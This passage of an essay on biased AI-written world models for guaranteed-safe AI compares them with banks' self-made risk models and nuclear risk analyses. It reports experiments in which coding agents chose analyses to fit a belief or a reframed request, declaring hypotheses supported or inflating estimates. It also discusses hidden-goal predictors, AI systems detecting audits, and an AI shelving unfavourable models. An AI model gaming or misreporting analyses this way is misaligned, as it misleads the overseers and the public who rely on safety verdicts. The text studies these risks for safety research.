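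Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration survey as Miao and colleagues, with newer models. When they told an agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, its average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. They then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Anthropic's agent Claude Code then declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly moved. Codex did so in 5 runs, up from 3.

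Under this instruction, Claude Code mostly changed how it drew conclusions from its estimates. Twelve of its 20 plans had no rule for what would count as support, and at least ten of those twelve runs ended in support. Without the instruction, nine plans had no such rule, and only two of those nine runs ended in support.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
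|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | Two opposing beliefs | Hypothesis probably false or true | One belief or none |
| Search | Ten required rounds, with a reminder of the belief in each | Up to the agent | Up to the agent |
| Outcome measured | The one estimate the agent reported | Share of runs declaring support | Average of all estimates, and the verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | 72% of the human gap | Modest | None detected |

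Several possible explanations don't account for the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues left the agents less room for choice by fixing in advance which quantity to estimate, but Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they did the same. Bertran and colleagues also used older models than Miao and colleagues, so the disagreement can't be explained by newer models being less suggestible. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with no belief, which should give a smaller gap than comparing two opposite beliefs, but probably not one close to zero.

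The search is a more likely explanation. Miao and colleagues' agents read their beliefs before the first round, but the gap was near zero in that round. It grew in later rounds, when the agents had results to react to and were told at the start of each round to recall their perspective. They also had to choose a single number at the end, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over everything an agent had estimated. A belief may therefore have little effect until an agent can see which choices suit it. The experiment can't separate the effects of the results and the reminders, because every round after the first had both.

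### Requests that sound respectable

An operator can get a favourable result from an AI system without asking for one directly. Asher and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents analyse four published political science data sets in which the original studies had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts and refused direct requests for significant results, calling them scientific misconduct. When the prompt described the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents tried one analysis after another and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was larger where the research design gave the analyst more freedom.

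For the dam, such a prompt might be "calculate the flood risk under the full range of permissible assumptions, and report the lower end". A careful auditor would make the first half of this request. An AI author that refuses to cheat would probably carry out the whole request, and the operator could then submit only the low-risk model.

Balani and Panda's experiment suggests that pressure can also distort a report in an unexpected direction. They gave a language model summaries of study results with one of four instructions and collected 480 responses. When told to look only for weaknesses, the model wrongly judged a genuine effect doubtful in 97% of responses. It also drew a wrong conclusion in all 30 responses where it was told to search hard for any sign of significance in a study too small to settle the question. Most of those 30 stated too confidently that there was no effect.

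In a safety analysis, this mistake makes a pass more likely. An author makes it by treating forty years of river records without a 1-in-250-year flood as good evidence that the risk is low, because forty years is a small sample for such a rare event. The evidence that the model makes this mistake is limited, since the data were synthetic and another language model scored the responses. The model also reached the right conclusion in all 120 responses, whatever the instruction, when the summary showed that an apparent effect had another explanation.

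### From data analysis to world models

These experiments show that an AI agent can choose among acceptable analyses to suit a belief or an instruction, and that reviewers who see only the chosen analysis usually accept it. One of Miao and colleagues' agents ran its 100 analyses in about 15 minutes for $1.68. None of the experiments had an agent write a simulator, a formal model or a safety specification, but Miao and colleagues write that the same logic applies to any quantitative claim that depends on choosing among reasonable ways to produce the evidence. This seems right for the mechanism, and a world model clearly involves such choices. The percentages don't carry over, because they depend on the data sets, the prompts and the models.

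There are two reasons to expect a larger bias in world models. An agent analysing a survey has to work with the answers people gave, but an AI writing the dam model decides whether to include the lower town. Asher and colleagues found more inflation where there was more freedom, and a model of rare floods leaves its writer a lot of freedom. The work would also resemble Miao and colleagues' set-up more than the others, because the AI would probably write a model, run the verifier and revise the model if it failed, with the goal of a working controller in its prompt throughout.

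In guaranteed-safe AI, however, a fixed specification would remove much of this problem if AI authors behave like the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment. Claude Code reached its favourable verdicts partly by leaving out the rule that should have linked estimates to conclusions. An AI writing a world model can't do that if the operator has fixed the limit in advance and the verifier computes the verdict. Bias could then affect only the estimates, which barely moved in the experiment.

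A direct test could settle which experiment is the better guide. Researchers could give several hundred agents the same river records and the same controller, tell half of them that the operator hopes for a pass, and log every draft. In each half, only some agents would see the verifier's output after each draft. If being told of the operator's hope lowered the estimates only among agents that saw the output, the bias would come from revision, and auditors would know to ask for the drafts. Researchers could also use the logs to measure how much honest drafts vary, which they need to know for the best-of-many calculation.

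### Giving the author no stake

A different approach is to have the assumptions written by an AI that gains nothing when the verifier gives a pass. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system whose only task is to answer questions about the world with probabilities. It is "disinterested" because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers. Training rewards it for coming close to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a fixed body of data. What happens after it answers may not affect that reward, and developers may not choose between versions of it based on their results in use. For the dam, a pass from the verifier could therefore never influence the training of the system that supplied the probabilities.

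The training data also separate what people claim from what is true. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states its product is safe. The system records this as evidence that the company made the statement and leaves open whether the product is safe. It would likewise treat an operator's hope for a pass as a fact about the operator, not as evidence about the river. Any planning happens in separate program code that people can inspect, and a guardrail withholds answers if the predicted risk of harm is too high.

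Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training nevertheless yields a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a serious harm above a set threshold even behind the guardrail. Picture all the predictors that random initialisation could produce, sorted by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones at any score, and let C be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

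P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 50, the chance would be at most 1 in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors, and random predictors hardly ever produce such a pattern. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favours that pattern, but they have not measured either number.

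The safety case also assumes that training ignores consequences and that the prior and the data are neutral. Neutrality is the hardest of these to secure for a dam, because even a perfect Bayesian answer about extreme rainfall would mostly reflect the prior that someone chose. Bengio and colleagues exclude from their proof any prior or data set engineered to mislead, and data that contain too little information to reveal a hazard. They also state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

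They discuss several objections. One is that a capable predictor might learn to steer the world so that its predictions come true. They reply that training never rewards this, since later outcomes can enter only as ordinary data for a future training run. Another is that training might accidentally produce a system with a hidden goal, which gives plausible reasons while concealing what it knows. They answer that such a system would have to give a consistent pattern of false answers, which is rare and would make it less accurate, and that it would have to state its reasoning in sentences people can check. They concede that some of what a system knows might never be expressed in words.

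Even if these replies succeed, the proof doesn't cover the bias in the dam example. It concerns harms that chance alone would almost never produce, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes. In the calculation above, 1% of honest drafts pass by chance, and a fourfold error in one estimate can occur without coordination.

A disinterested predictor would still remove two of the three sources of bias, the reward for passing and the wish in the prompt. It might also weaken the third, the choice among many drafts. If its answers stayed the same however the operator worded the question, the drafts would vary less, and halving their spread would cut the chance of a lucky pass among 100 drafts from 65% to about 1 in 5,000. But the operator, or the planning code, still decides what to ask. If nobody asks about the lower town, the model will leave out half the floods,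 even if the predictor answers every question about the upper town honestly.

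## What happened when banks wrote the risk models that regulate them?

Unlike a disinterested predictor, a bank has a stake in what its risk model shows. Since the 1990s, regulators have let large banks use their own models to work out how much capital they must hold, and a bank whose model shows less risk can hold less. Capital here means equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but raises its financing costs, so a bank gains from a low risk estimate much as the dam's operator gains from a pass.

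### How an estimate becomes a requirement

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, began in 1988 with a few broad classes of loan and a fixed charge for each. Its later Basel II standard, which Germany introduced in 2007, let a bank estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula converts that estimate into a risk weight, and then

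capital = required ratio × risk weight × size of loan

With a capital ratio of 8% and a risk weight of 50%, a bank must hold €40,000 of capital against a €1 million loan. If the bank lowers its estimate of the default probability and the weight drops to 40%, it must hold €32,000. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut to a low estimate reduces the required capital by a lot.

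Supervisors approve the model and leave the individual estimates to the bank. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes how German supervisors certified models one loan portfolio at a time, withholding each approval until they felt comfortable that the model was reliable. Many banks had to keep recalibrating more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

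Banks measure the risk of trading losses with value-at-risk, the loss they expect to exceed only 1% of the time. The regulatory version covers ten trading days, so a value-at-risk of $150 million means the bank expects to lose more than that in one ten-day period out of a hundred. A bank that reports a lower figure gets a lower capital charge.

Supervisors can check a bank's risk model in a way that isn't possible for a dam, by counting the days on which the bank's actual loss exceeded the model's one-day forecast. An accurate model should miss two or three times in a year of about 250 trading days. A bank whose model misses five or more times faces an extra capital charge and closer scrutiny. Otherwise, the Basel rules largely let the bank choose its method, as long as it validates the model and gets approval for broader changes.

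### Three permitted choices

Plosser and Santos, Begley and colleagues, and others had earlier found that banks understated risk, but they had treated the models as black boxes. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked at the modelling choices themselves. They read the public reports of 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2019 and recorded three things that the rules let a bank decide.

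One modelling choice is the simulation method. In historical simulation, a bank applies the market movements of past days to the portfolio it holds now. In Monte Carlo simulation, it draws random movements from a model fitted to past data, which can produce combinations that have never occurred. Monte Carlo covers more scenarios but takes more work and is harder to interpret. Fewer than half of the 17 banks used it after the 2008 financial crisis.

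A bank also chooses the holding period. It can model ten days directly, assuming its positions stay the same throughout, or model one day and multiply the result by √10 (about 3.16). It also chooses how much history to use. The minimum is one year, and in a calm period the last year may not include a bad week, so a bank that uses only that year can leave large losses out of its data.

The differences in reported risk were large:

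| Choice | More conservative option | Reported risk | Days on which losses exceeded the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation method | Monte Carlo | about 10% higher | 55% fewer |
| Holding period | One day, scaled up | about 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Length of data | More than one year | about 50% higher | 38% more |

If the three effects multiplied, a bank that made every conservative choice would report nearly twice the risk of a bank with the same portfolio that made none (1.10 × 1.13 × 1.50 = 1.86). That is less than the sixfold change in the dam example, but the dam's figures were invented and these come from real banks.

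Each of the three numbers has a weakness. The 10% is only weakly significant, because few banks switched simulation method. The 13% may partly reflect Mariathasan and colleagues' own scaling, because they multiplied a bank's figure by √10 when it published only a one-day figure. The 50% comes from comparing different banks, since only Morgan Stanley changed the length of its data during those years. It is also a rough conversion of a log difference of 0.52, which is equivalent to 68%. Banks with longer data reported more risk and also missed their forecasts more often, as one would expect if they simply held riskier portfolios. However, Mariathasan and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to the crisis, when older data from calm years made forecasts too low.

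### Why penalties rarely followed

A bank could use a model that gave lower risk estimates without much fear of a penalty, because it usually had fewer than the five misses a year that trigger the extra charge. The 17 banks averaged 0.35 misses a quarter, or 1.4 a year. From 2011 to 2019 the average was only about 0.2 a quarter, or 0.8 a year. If lower risk estimates doubled that to 1.6 a year, and the misses were independent, the chance of reaching five in a year would be about 2%.

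So by the supervisors' own test, most of these models were too cautious most of the time, but they failed in the crisis. The average rose from 0.1 misses a quarter in 2002 to 2006 to 1.1 in 2007 to 2010. A supervisor who counted misses in 2006 would have found almost none, and the count only became informative once banks were already taking the losses that the capital was meant to cover.

### Which banks chose the softer models

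Banks with little equity have the most to gain from a low requirement. Mariathasan and colleagues found that a bank was, on average, about 30 percentage points less likely to make each of the conservative choices than a bank with about 2.7 times its ratio of equity to assets. If one bank has half the equity ratio of another, the gap is about 20 points.

A lack of money for elaborate models may partly explain why low-equity banks were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation. But it doesn't explain why they were also less likely to scale up a one-day figure, which is the easy way to handle the holding period. Safer portfolios could also justify their lower figures, but *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026), the version of the paper due to appear in a finance journal, makes this less plausible. It reports that banks with a softer simulation method had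 higher actual market risk while reporting less of it.

Supervision seems to have helped somewhat. In countries with more supervisors per bank, the gap between low-equity and high-equity banks was smaller for the simulation method and the length of data, but larger for the holding period. Mariathasan and colleagues also found 252 model changes that supervisors had approved, and roughly 60% of them lowered the bank's requirement. Low-equity banks were less likely than others to get approval for a stricter model, but no more likely to get it for a looser one. Mariathasan and colleagues take this as a sign that supervisors rejected some of the looser models, but this is only a guess because banks do not publish rejected applications. An auditor who sees one draft of a dam model and none of the discarded ones has the same problem.

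### One firm, two estimates

Behn and colleagues had a cleaner comparison because Germany introduced Basel II slowly. Supervisors approved portfolios one by one, so for some years a large bank would have some loans in approved portfolios and others in portfolios still waiting for approval. The bank made the same kind of default estimates for both, but those estimates set the capital requirement only for the approved portfolios.

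Some firms had a loan in an approved portfolio at one such bank and a loan in a waiting portfolio at another. Both banks estimated the probability that the firm would default within a year. Behn and colleagues found that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower in the approved portfolios, where they counted towards capital, which cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The comparison is between estimates for the same firm in the same year, and the result held when they also allowed for differences between banks in each year.

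In an earlier version of the paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016) found that the estimates used to set capital requirements also underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that expected 10 defaults among 1,000 loans would have had 15 to 20. If regulators had used actual default rates instead, the capital required for these loans would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

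The banks may have been honestly wrong, since the period includes the financial crisis, which surprised nearly everyone. But a general surprise should have affected both kinds of loan, and the pattern appears in every year up to 2012, including the recovery. Supervisors often waited for more data before letting a portfolio move, so their order of approval might explain a difference between portfolios. It doesn't easily explain why the shortfall was larger where banks gained more from it. The shortfall was largest for the firms that looked safest, for which the formula is steepest, and larger at banks with little spare capital and at those whose business was mostly lending. The gap between requirements and losses was also wider where banks estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves.

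Interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew their risk estimates were too low. Behn and colleagues found that banks charged more on the loans in approved portfolios, although their models rated those loans as safer. A bank can hold less capital if it gives its regulator an estimate that is too low, but it loses money if it uses that estimate to set interest rates. The evidence is indirect, because the credit register did not record interest rates and Behn and colleagues had to infer them from firms' accounts. Rates also depend on things other than default risk. Among loans to the same firm, rates were sometimes similar rather than higher, but a bank that believed its lower estimates should still have charged less.

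If the banks did know, they don't seem to have lowered the estimates for loans they already held. When an existing loan moved into an approved portfolio, its default estimate did not change significantly. The extra shortfall was in new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform were further below actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before it, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

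Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. For example, a loan officer who senses that a firm is in trouble might no longer have much reason to record it. The model would then become less accurate even though nobody had changed it, and the bank could lend more to firms whose risk the model underestimated. Banks that adopted their own models did increase their lending by about 9% relative to banks that kept fixed weights, especially to firms with low default estimates.

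### What supervisors did about it

European supervisors re-examined the models they had approved. The European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, published in 2021, found that banks' modelling choices contributed to underestimating their capital requirements, according to Mariathasan and colleagues' summary. The Basel Committee had already decided in 2017 to replace the four ways of calculating operational risk (losses from things like fraud and failed systems) with one standard formula, and to limit how far banks' models could reduce the requirements for credit and market risk. William Coen, a former secretary general of the committee, has called for external auditors to help assess banks' risk weights.

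US regulators want to restrict banks' models further. The largest US banks now calculate their capital requirements twice, once with their own models and once with standard weights, and must meet the stricter result, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. A 2023 proposal to drop the models for credit and operational risk failed after opposition from Congress, the industry and some of the Federal Reserve's own governors. The Federal Reserve and two other agencies tried again on 19 March 2026. Under their new proposal, the largest banks would use standard weights for credit risk, a formula without internal models for operational risk and a "more restrictive hybrid approach" for market risk, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). The trading models that Mariathasan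 and colleagues studied would therefore probably remain in partial use.

In the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), the agencies present the proposal as a way to streamline the rules. The whole package would also lower the core capital requirements of the largest banks, so the proposal should not be read simply as a verdict on gaming. Mayer Brown puts the reduction at 2.4%. Federal Reserve staff put it at 4.8%, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). The Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose the rules, with Governor Michael Barr against.

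As of 6 December 2026, the rule was not final. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The Fed has scheduled the vote for 10 December, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The largest banks would then move to the new requirements over five years.

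### From banks to AI authors

The banks' incentive doesn't apply directly to an AI author, which has no shareholders and pays nothing for capital. Any bias would have to come from its training, its prompt or the selection of its drafts. The sizes of the effects don't carry over either, because they depend on the banks' portfolios and the Basel formulas.

Approving a method and then trusting whoever uses it is a weak safeguard for AI-written world models, as it was for banks. Banks chose among methods that supervisors accepted, and the supervisors' test of results caught little in normal times. An auditor of the dam model would have even less evidence. A bank's forecasts can be tested about 250 times a year, but the dam model's can be tested only once a year, and floods are too rare for forty years of records to show which model is right.

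The German loans also suggest that bias can arise without anyone lowering an estimate, as it can when a developer keeps only the world-model drafts that pass.

An AI author could game the rules much faster than a bank. The 252 approved changes average less than one per bank per year, while one of Miao and colleagues' agents ran 100 analyses in about 15 minutes. But an auditor can repeat Behn and colleagues' comparison much more easily on an AI system than on a bank. The auditor could adapt the experiment with river records suggested above, telling half the agents that their estimate will decide whether a controller passes and the other half that it is for a textbook. If the first group's estimates were consistently lower, that would be evidence of bias even if nobody knew the true flood risk. The test could miss a bias that training had built into every estimate, and a capable system might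 guess which runs were part of the test.

Bank regulators also have a fallback that may not exist for guaranteed-safe AI. If they stop trusting banks' models, they can set standard risk weights, because thousands of banks make similar loans and defaults are common enough to count. A dam regulator could perhaps prescribe a rainfall curve and a minimum distance downstream, but nobody has a standard formula for an AI system that deals with the world economy.

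## How did assumptions shape the results of nuclear risk analyses?

Nuclear operators can't check their risk models against daily results, as banks can with trading models, because the accidents they model almost never happen. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a core melting. At 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above about one core melt per 100 reactor-years, so any claim that the risk is much lower has to rest on a model.

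### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

Engineers write such models using probabilistic risk assessment. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analyst first lists initiating events, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the core, and estimates how often each will happen. An event tree follows the plant's response forward in time, branching wherever a safety system may work or fail. Each path ends in either a safe shutdown or core damage. To find the probability at a branch, the analyst draws a fault tree like the Maeslant barrier's, working backwards from a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

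Suppose, with invented figures, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, so this path leads to core damage once in 10 million years. The analyst adds up the frequencies of all paths that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. If the pumps do not fail independently, and one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a fire, the pipe-break path becomes about ten times as frequent.

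A real plant may have billions of paths, according to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). Analysts therefore must choose which to follow, and no analysis is complete.

In the United States, the operator normally writes the risk assessment of its own plant and records its key assumptions, and engineers from elsewhere in the industry review it. The NRC keeps its own models of the same plants. It uses risk estimates to grade the faults its inspectors find, from green to red, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *PRA Nuclear Power Safety* explains. The operator and the NRC each calculate how much a fault raised the core damage frequency, and their answers often differ, according to Devanney, a blogger critical of the method. A lower estimate can mean a milder grade, so an operator, like a bank, can benefit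 when its own model gives a low estimate of risk.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first assessment of this kind for commercial reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, started the study in 1972 and recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead it. The AEC told Congress that the study would inform a decision about the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. The AEC had a stake in the result because its job included promoting nuclear power.

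In its press release on the three-year study, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. It put the chance that someone living near a plant would die in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. The NRC's chairman at the time called the report "a soundly based and impressive work". Hendrie (1979), a later chairman, quoted this praise when he sent Congress the commission's revised view of the report.

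The study's Executive Summary, by far its most widely read part, compared deaths from reactor accidents with deaths from things like car crashes and hurricanes. For reactors, it counted only people who would die soon after the accident. The comparison left out the later cancers, thyroid damage, genetic defects and contaminated land that the full study had also calculated.

The study's fatality figures counted only early deaths, which are easier than cancers decades later to compare with drownings. No rule forbade this narrow count, but reviewers of the draft had often asked the study's staff to label the figures "early fatalities", and the staff kept "fatalities". The NRC later appointed Lewis and colleagues to review the study after a congressman expressed misgivings, and they called the staff's decision an egregious failure to respond. The narrow count helped the industry and the NRC because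 it made reactors look safer than the study's own results did.

**How the study filled gaps in its data.** The team needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, all three fail with probability 10⁻¹². If instead every hundredth failure of one rod takes the others with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team treated these as a lower and an upper bound and assumed that the true value followed a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best estimate was then the geometric mean:

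√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

With an ordinary bell curve, the best estimate would have been the arithmetic mean:

(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

That is 500 times higher, and the data did not favour either curve. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Like the dam author's light-tailed rainfall curve, the chosen curve is a prior that determines the answer where there are no data.

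This was an extreme case. Lewis and colleagues thought the log-normal curve would be wrong by at most a factor of three where the study had data to fit. For the failure of the whole shutdown system, a calculation from later operating experience gave a figure only four to five times the study's estimate.

Other errors made reactors look too dangerous. The team smoothed its results across categories of accident, which raised the total risk without good reason. It also gave almost no credit for improvisation by operators, which had saved the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama during a fire in 1975. Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and were sure only that its stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. The power industry's research institute replied that the results were most likely too pessimistic, and that if they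 were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four, according to *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*.

Errors in both directions suggest honest mistakes in the calculations, because an author trying to get a low number would be unlikely to leave in so many that raised it. The study's presentation is more suspect, and so is its omission of a long write-up on quality control at reactors. Gilbert, a member of the team, had written memos about whether to look only for evidence that quality control was adequate or to examine the defects that inspectors had found, and recommended examining the defects.

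The team said the write-up was not germane, but Gilbert told the reviewers that its facts were "indisputable" and that leaving it out was right because opponents of nuclear power could have misused them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, accused the team of deliberate dishonesty. Lewis and colleagues found the charge without merit, though they strongly disapproved of the team having seriously considered a one-sided search. One of the seven reviewers, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, dissociated himself from that section. Gilbert's explanation points to a self-serving omission, but he had not made the decision, and the record doesn't show what the study's leaders were thinking.

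In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable, but it did not give up the method. Hendrie enclosed instructions that let staff use the study to compare designs or rank accidents, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision.

Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. The study had named small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving them enough attention. So the study was useful for finding weak points even though nobody could trust its estimate of total risk. This is a problem for guaranteed-safe AI, because a verifier needs that total to check whether risk stays below a fixed limit.

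### The wave at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received its licences for the Fukushima Daiichi plant between 1966 and 1972, it had assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. This was the highest wave recorded at a port 40 kilometres away after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. This history comes from the *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations.

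In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for estimating tsunami heights from past tsunamis with reliable historical traces, which left out prehistoric ones. TEPCO used it to raise the design height to 5.7 metres. Five months later, the government's earthquake research body concluded that a tsunami-causing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's east coast, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's calculations had assumed no such earthquake would occur there.

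The assumption excluded a behaviour from the analysis, which was permissible in 2002. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had no method of its own and made no particular comment when it received TEPCO's results that year.

In 2006 the government revised its seismic guide, and NISA told operators to recheck their plants, including against tsunamis of very low probability. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, uses court records to reconstruct TEPCO's response. By the end of 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers had decided they should adopt the research body's view. In spring 2008 a contractor took the model of an earthquake further north, moved it to the waters off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres, higher than the main site, which was 10 metres above the sea.

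| Date | Assumed source of the tsunami | Height at the plant (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–1972 | Chilean earthquake of 1960 | 3.1 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Large earthquake moved to the waters off Fukushima | 15.7 |
| 2008 | Jogan tsunami of the year 869, from a draft model | more than 9 |
| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 |
| March 2011 | Actual tsunami | more than 15 |

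The engineers began to study breakwaters and a seawall. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided instead to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to research the question. TEPCO would keep the existing design height until the society answered. In early 2009 TEPCO updated that height with the latest seabed and tide data, which added 40 centimetres. TEPCO was still using the 2002 method, according to its *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*.

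The referral then made it harder to do anything else. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a body to coordinate work on tsunami protection across the groups in their department, nuclear asset management. A manager in another group asked how he could raise the problem with busy manufacturers when nobody had settled the water level. The civil engineers could not settle it because they had to wait for the research.

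TEPCO argued that the 15.7-metre result was hypothetical. A spokesman said the company had run the trial voluntarily, "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. No earlier tsunami was known to have started in that part of the trench. The model of the Jogan tsunami was also unfinished, and TEPCO's own survey found no Jogan sediment in the south of the prefecture.

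The magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 was far larger than the one assumed in TEPCO's trial calculation, so the close match between the calculated 15.7 metres and the actual wave was partly luck. But TEPCO didn't need an exact height to see a problem, because any wave well above 10 metres would flood the site.

The testimony also suggests that doubts about the science were not the main reason for waiting. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers, and that he had thought defences against such a wave were unrealistic. The head of the civil engineering group saw the referral as "buying time". One of his engineers expected the research to confirm that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of nothing that contradicted the research body.

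Even here, self-interest and honest doubt are hard to separate. TEPCO saved or postponed the cost of new defences, but Masao Yoshida, the head of the department, seems to have sincerely doubted the new estimate. He later described himself as almost an amateur in the field. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and higher courts upheld the ruling. The evidence shows that managers judged the assumption partly by what accepting it would cost them, but not that any of them expected the wave. The choice of method in 2002 looks more innocent, because TEPCO was following its profession's standard and did not yet have an unwelcome result to avoid.

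TEPCO also tried to influence its sources. On 3 March 2011 it asked officials to reword a draft government assessment that, in its view, suggested earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. A revised draft five days later added that there was not enough data to tell whether they had. *TEPCO knew of tsunami danger in 2008* reports that TEPCO presented its 2008 calculations to NISA on 7 March. The tsunami struck four days later, and more than 110,000 people had to leave their homes. Most of the evidence about the decision to wait became public only in criminal trials between 2017 and 2019.

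An AI that writes a world model could, like TEPCO, avoid using an unfavourable result without falsifying a calculation. It could mark the unfavourable model "under review" and submit the established one to the verifier. To catch this, an auditor would need the unfavourable result and a rule for which model applies while research continues.

### Fifty miles from the pool

Nuclear plants keep used fuel, often tightly packed, in pools of water. If a pool drained, the fuel could overheat, catch fire and release a great deal of radioactivity. After Fukushima, the NRC considered making operators move older fuel into dry casks sooner. Its cost-benefit analysis counted harm only within 50 miles of a plant and left out terrorism. Under those assumptions, the benefits did not justify the cost, and in 2014 the NRC decided not to require the move.

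Michael Schoeppner, Edwin Lyman and von Hippel, by then a long-standing critic of the NRC, objected that the wind could carry dangerous contamination much further than 50 miles, and that both omissions made the benefits look too small. The first omission is a model boundary and the second is an excluded behaviour. Both favoured operators, who avoided the cost of the casks.

The NRC had reasons for each of these assumptions. Fifty miles was its usual distance in cost–benefit studies, so nobody had picked it to defeat this proposal. It dealt with terrorism through separate security rules and had no credible way to estimate the probability of an attack. Lewis and colleagues had accepted that last reason in 1978, when they called the Reactor Safety Study's omission of sabotage "deliberate, and proper". Von Hippel, a member of their panel, recorded no dissent on the point.

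That reason for leaving out sabotage is weaker in a cost–benefit analysis, however. An analyst can leave sabotage out of a study and say that the total covers only accidents. But when a regulator uses that total to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, leaving out attacks has the same effect as setting their probability to zero. The NRC could have asked how likely an attack would have to be to change the decision. For example, if accidents alone justified a third of the cost, attacks that did the same damage would have to be twice as likely as accidents for the measure to pay for itself.

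The 50-mile limit was at least open to inspection, because the NRC's staff also published calculations that counted harm at greater distances. Critics could therefore attack the assumption without a leak or a trial. In some of these calculations, when combined with other high estimates, the benefits of the move exceeded its costs. The staff still advised against it because they estimated that any one person's risk of dying was far below the NRC's safety goals. The record contains no good evidence that the NRC made either omission in order to reach its verdict, though it kept both after learning that they mattered.

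In May 2025 an executive order directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations, including by setting thresholds that keep safety assessments focused on credible, realistic risks. Such thresholds could save analysts from working through absurd scenarios, but someone has to decide which risks are credible. In 2008, for example, TEPCO's managers did not think a 15.7-metre wave was credible enough to design for.

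## How did carmakers and carbon projects gain from permitted assumptions?

Core melts are too rare to test a nuclear risk model, but drivers can check a car's official fuel consumption whenever they fill the tank. Even so, the gap between official and actual consumption in Europe grew for more than a decade, largely because of choices the rules allowed.

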